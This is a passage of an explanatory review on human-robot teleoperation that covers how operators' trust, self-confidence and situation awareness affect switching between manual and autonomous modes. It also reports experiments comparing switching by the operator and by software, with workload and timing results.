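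Lee tested the idea in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*. A time-series model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained between 61% and 86% of the variance in operators' use of three automatic controllers, and a further experiment with different faults gave similar results. This is a very good fit for human behaviour, though some of it may come from the individual biases and from operators repeating what they did on the previous trial. Because the plant had no confidence display, the results show that trust matters when operators have only their own experience of the automation to judge it by, but do not show how operators behave when a cue is available.

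Self-confidence is a third possible explanation of the corridor result. People with the display rated their own performance higher. If the display made them more confident in their driving, they would have had more reason to take over at the same level of trust. However, greater self-confidence should make operators steer more throughout the run, whereas the drop in wrong turns suggests that these operators steered at the right times. The younger group may also have been more confident to begin with.

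Self-confidence can be badly wrong. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation copied each person's behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, yet people were more confident in themselves than in the automation. A display of the robot's confidence would not correct this bias. Lee and See also cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and use of it more in a familiar city, where they were confident of finding their own way.

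### Trust and personality with a remote robot

In *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021) measured both trust and self-trust in people driving a robot remotely. Twenty participants each made five trips through a simulated disaster site to a victim and back. For ten participants, only the operator could change the mode, while for the other ten the software could change it too. On every trip, 30 seconds of laser noise degraded the autonomous mode, and for another 30 seconds the operator had to compare rotated 3D objects. After each trip, participants used a five-point scale to answer two questions each about their trust in the robot, their trust in themselves, and how well they and the robot understood each other's intentions.

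Trust in the robot was not significantly correlated with the number of switches or with time in the autonomous mode in either group. This supports the cue account only weakly, because with ten people a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant. Average trust was also 4.4 and 4.7 out of 5, so participants barely differed in the trust that was supposed to predict their switching. The team also doesn't report testing the difference between trust and self-trust, which Lee and Moray's model uses.

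Trust stayed high even though the robot's navigation got worse on every trip. Participants could see the laser noise on the map, and their training had prepared them for it. Chiou and colleagues had already observed operators using such noise as a cue, switching to manual control as soon as it appeared and before the robot's driving got worse. If participants in the 2021 experiment did the same, they had little reason to trust the robot less because of the noise.

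The strongest predictor of switching was how well people felt that they and the robot understood each other. In the group that shared control with the software, people who felt this more strongly made fewer switches themselves (a correlation of −0.66) and finished faster (−0.72). In the other group, people who trusted themselves more reported a lower workload (−0.79). These correlations are large, but comparing three scales with six other measures in two groups gives 36 tests, and about two would be significant by chance.

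The team also measured locus of control, which is how strongly people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, determine what happens to them. It was not significantly related to switching or to time in the autonomous mode, which took up nearly 80% of the average trip. But when only the operator could change mode, those who believed more strongly in their own control trusted the robot less (−0.67). Everyone in the sample scored average or high, so the experiment can't show how people who feel they have little control would behave.

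Operators' habits may matter more. In an earlier simulation by Chiou's team, people who switched often when only they could change mode also switched often when the software could change it as well (a correlation of 0.85), even though the sessions were seven months apart. The number of switches wasn't related to performance in either session. Part of any difference in switching between two small groups may therefore come from the habits of the people in them.

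### Less awareness, more trust

The Lowell and Carnegie Mellon team also tested what happens when operators know less about the robot's surroundings. In *Influence of situation awareness on control allocation for remote robots*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2013) found that people with poor situation awareness used the autonomous mode more and performed worse, even when the automation was working reliably. According to the project report on Grantome, reducing operators' situation awareness also increased their trust in the robot. The report gives only a one-sentence summary with no figures, so the finding on trust is less certain than the finding on use of the autonomous mode.

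Operators with a poor view see fewer of the robot's mistakes and find it harder to steer by hand, so they rely on the autonomous mode and may come to think better of it. This trust can reinforce itself, because operators watch automation less closely when they trust it, as Muir and Moray found, and then notice fewer faults.

Higher trust is therefore a bad goal for a display. A designer judged on trust scores could raise them by shrinking the camera picture. A good display might lower average trust by making faults visible, as in Helldin's simulated car study, where drivers with a display trusted the car less and took over faster. The corridor study found no difference in trust, which is a failure only if the operators' trust didn't match the robot's reliability and stayed that way.

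Control allocation scores have the same weakness, because they also improved when Yanco's team made operators less aware of the surroundings. To know whether a display helps, researchers also need to measure wrong turns, collisions and missed victims.

### The costs of acting on every cue

An operator who follows every change in the display needs little judgement about the robot, but pays for it in other ways.

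Reading the display takes attention away from the camera picture. An operator who looks at the display for one second in every five is not looking at labels or victims for a fifth of the run. Even when operators notice a colour change in their peripheral vision, they usually look at the display to check it.

Switching takes effort, and much of it is probably in deciding when to switch, since pressing the button is easy. Chiou and colleagues compared runs in which only the software could change mode with runs in which the operator could change it too. Workload on the NASA Task Load Index was 28.9 when only the software could switch and 33.2 when both could. The order of the runs varied between participants, so practice is unlikely to explain the difference. But people finished about 18 seconds sooner when they could also switch, so the extra effort seems to have helped.

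Frequent switching also gives operators more chances to lose track of the active mode. In the hallway, someone who thinks they are in the robot-assisted mode can push the stick and get no response. Someone who thinks the robot is driving itself may turn to the gauges while it stands still. If an operator lost track after a hypothetical 2% of switches, the chance of at least one mix-up would be 4% in a run with two switches and 26% in a run with 15. Chiou's team guarded against mix-ups with an aircraft alarm sound, a synthetic voice that named the new mode and a notice on the screen, though an operator who switches 15 times a run might soon want to turn the alarm off.

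Finally, operators may stop responding to the display's warnings. Lee and See cite research in which people reacted more slowly to warnings after false alarms, and half the warnings from a fairly good indicator can be false. So operators' trust in the display matters even if they use it as a cue and their trust in the robot never changes. In the same research, rumours that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the slowdown. This is a reason to tell operators the true rate. It also suggests that a salesperson's optimistic claims could keep operators obeying a poor display.

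Lee and See also describe Meyer's distinction between acting when a warning appears and relaxing while a display shows that all is well. False alarms should mainly make operators less likely to act on warnings, while missed failures should mainly make them less likely to relax when the display shows no problem. False alarms may badly weaken operators' response to a display that appears only during failures, because they see it only when it is warning them.

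### Letting the software switch

If watching and deciding are the problem, the software could change the mode itself. Chiou and colleagues built a switcher that compares the robot's speed towards its goal with the speed that an ideal planner would choose, given a map without unexpected obstacles. It smooths the difference so that a brief pause doesn't count for much:

$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

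Here $e_t$ is the latest shortfall in speed and $E_t$ is its smoothed value. In the first version, the software changed mode whenever $E_t$ passed 0.07 metres per second. A robot that stops completely has a shortfall of 0.1, so the switch comes after 20 updates. This version switched too often in a pilot test, so its replacement used softer thresholds and never switched while the robot was reversing, because an operator who reverses is probably getting out of trouble.

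The switching software can take control from either the robot or the operator. A confidence display covers only the robot's failures, but the software also detects when a busy operator has left the robot idle in manual control. Like the robot-health score, though, it would not detect the hallway robot's wrong turns.

The team chose the settings by replaying earlier runs and matching the operators' switches. *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) also describes this method. Operators often switch for reasons unrelated to performance, so the software may reproduce some of their bad habits.

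The table shows average results from the team's two experiments, one with a simulated robot and 16 people, the other with a real robot and 12 people.

| | Only the operator switches | Operator or software switches | Only the software switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: time | 419 s | 374 s | 392 s |
| Simulation: workload | 43.6 | 33.2 | 28.9 |
| Simulation: switches | 10.4 | 13.6 | 3.1 |
| Real robot: time | 328 s | 350 s | Not tested |
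| Real robot: workload | 25.9 | 29.9 | Not tested |
| Real robot: switches | 9.1 | 15.1 | Not tested |

In the simulation, people who shared switching with the software drove faster, did the object task faster and reported less workload than when they had switched alone. Practice probably explains a good part of the gain, because they had done the runs alone seven months earlier. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches on average, and none for four of the 16 people, which seems too few to save 45 seconds. Reassurance may also have helped, since one participant said that even if they neglected the robot completely, it would "do something meaningful".

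The experiment with the real robot is the fairer comparison because it varied the order of the conditions, and it did not show the benefit. Participants searched offices for hazard signs and for stuffed animals that stood for victims. They were significantly faster than when they had to steer throughout (366 seconds) only if they alone controlled the switching between modes. Sharing that control with the software made no significant difference to their time or workload compared with switching alone, and the averages were slightly worse.

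Chiou and colleagues blame a conflict for control between the operator and the software. An operator would drive up to a hazard sign to read it, or edge past a box that wasn't on the map, and the software would detect a lack of progress towards the goal and switch to autonomous mode. The operator, still mid-manoeuvre, would switch back. The counts fit this account, since the software made 3.4 switches per run and the operators made about 2.6 more than when only they could switch, as if they had reversed most of the software's switches. Runs with more software switches also took longer (a correlation of 0.68), though the software may have switched more often for operators who were struggling.

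False alarms are more disruptive when the software acts on them than when it only displays them. An operator who doubts a red bar can glance at the label and carry on. If the software switches modes on a false alarm, the operator loses control and has to notice and switch back, possibly with the robot ten centimetres from a box.

*Evaluating Variable Autonomy for a Teleoperated Navigation Task in a Habituated Environment* found that switching by the robot improved efficiency and reduced workload compared with switching by the operator, but left operators less aware of the situation. If lower awareness also raises trust, as the Lowell project reported, operators could become more comfortable with automatic switching even as they become less able to correct it.

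Chiou's team suggests letting the operator and the software negotiate control, so that an operator in the middle of a manoeuvre could refuse to hand it over and the software could override a refusal in an emergency. It also suggests software that predicts what the operator is trying to do, which would have prevented the conflicts for control over hazard signs. The case for automatic switching is strongest when the operator can't respond, for example because the radio link has failed, since the operator and the software can't then compete for control.
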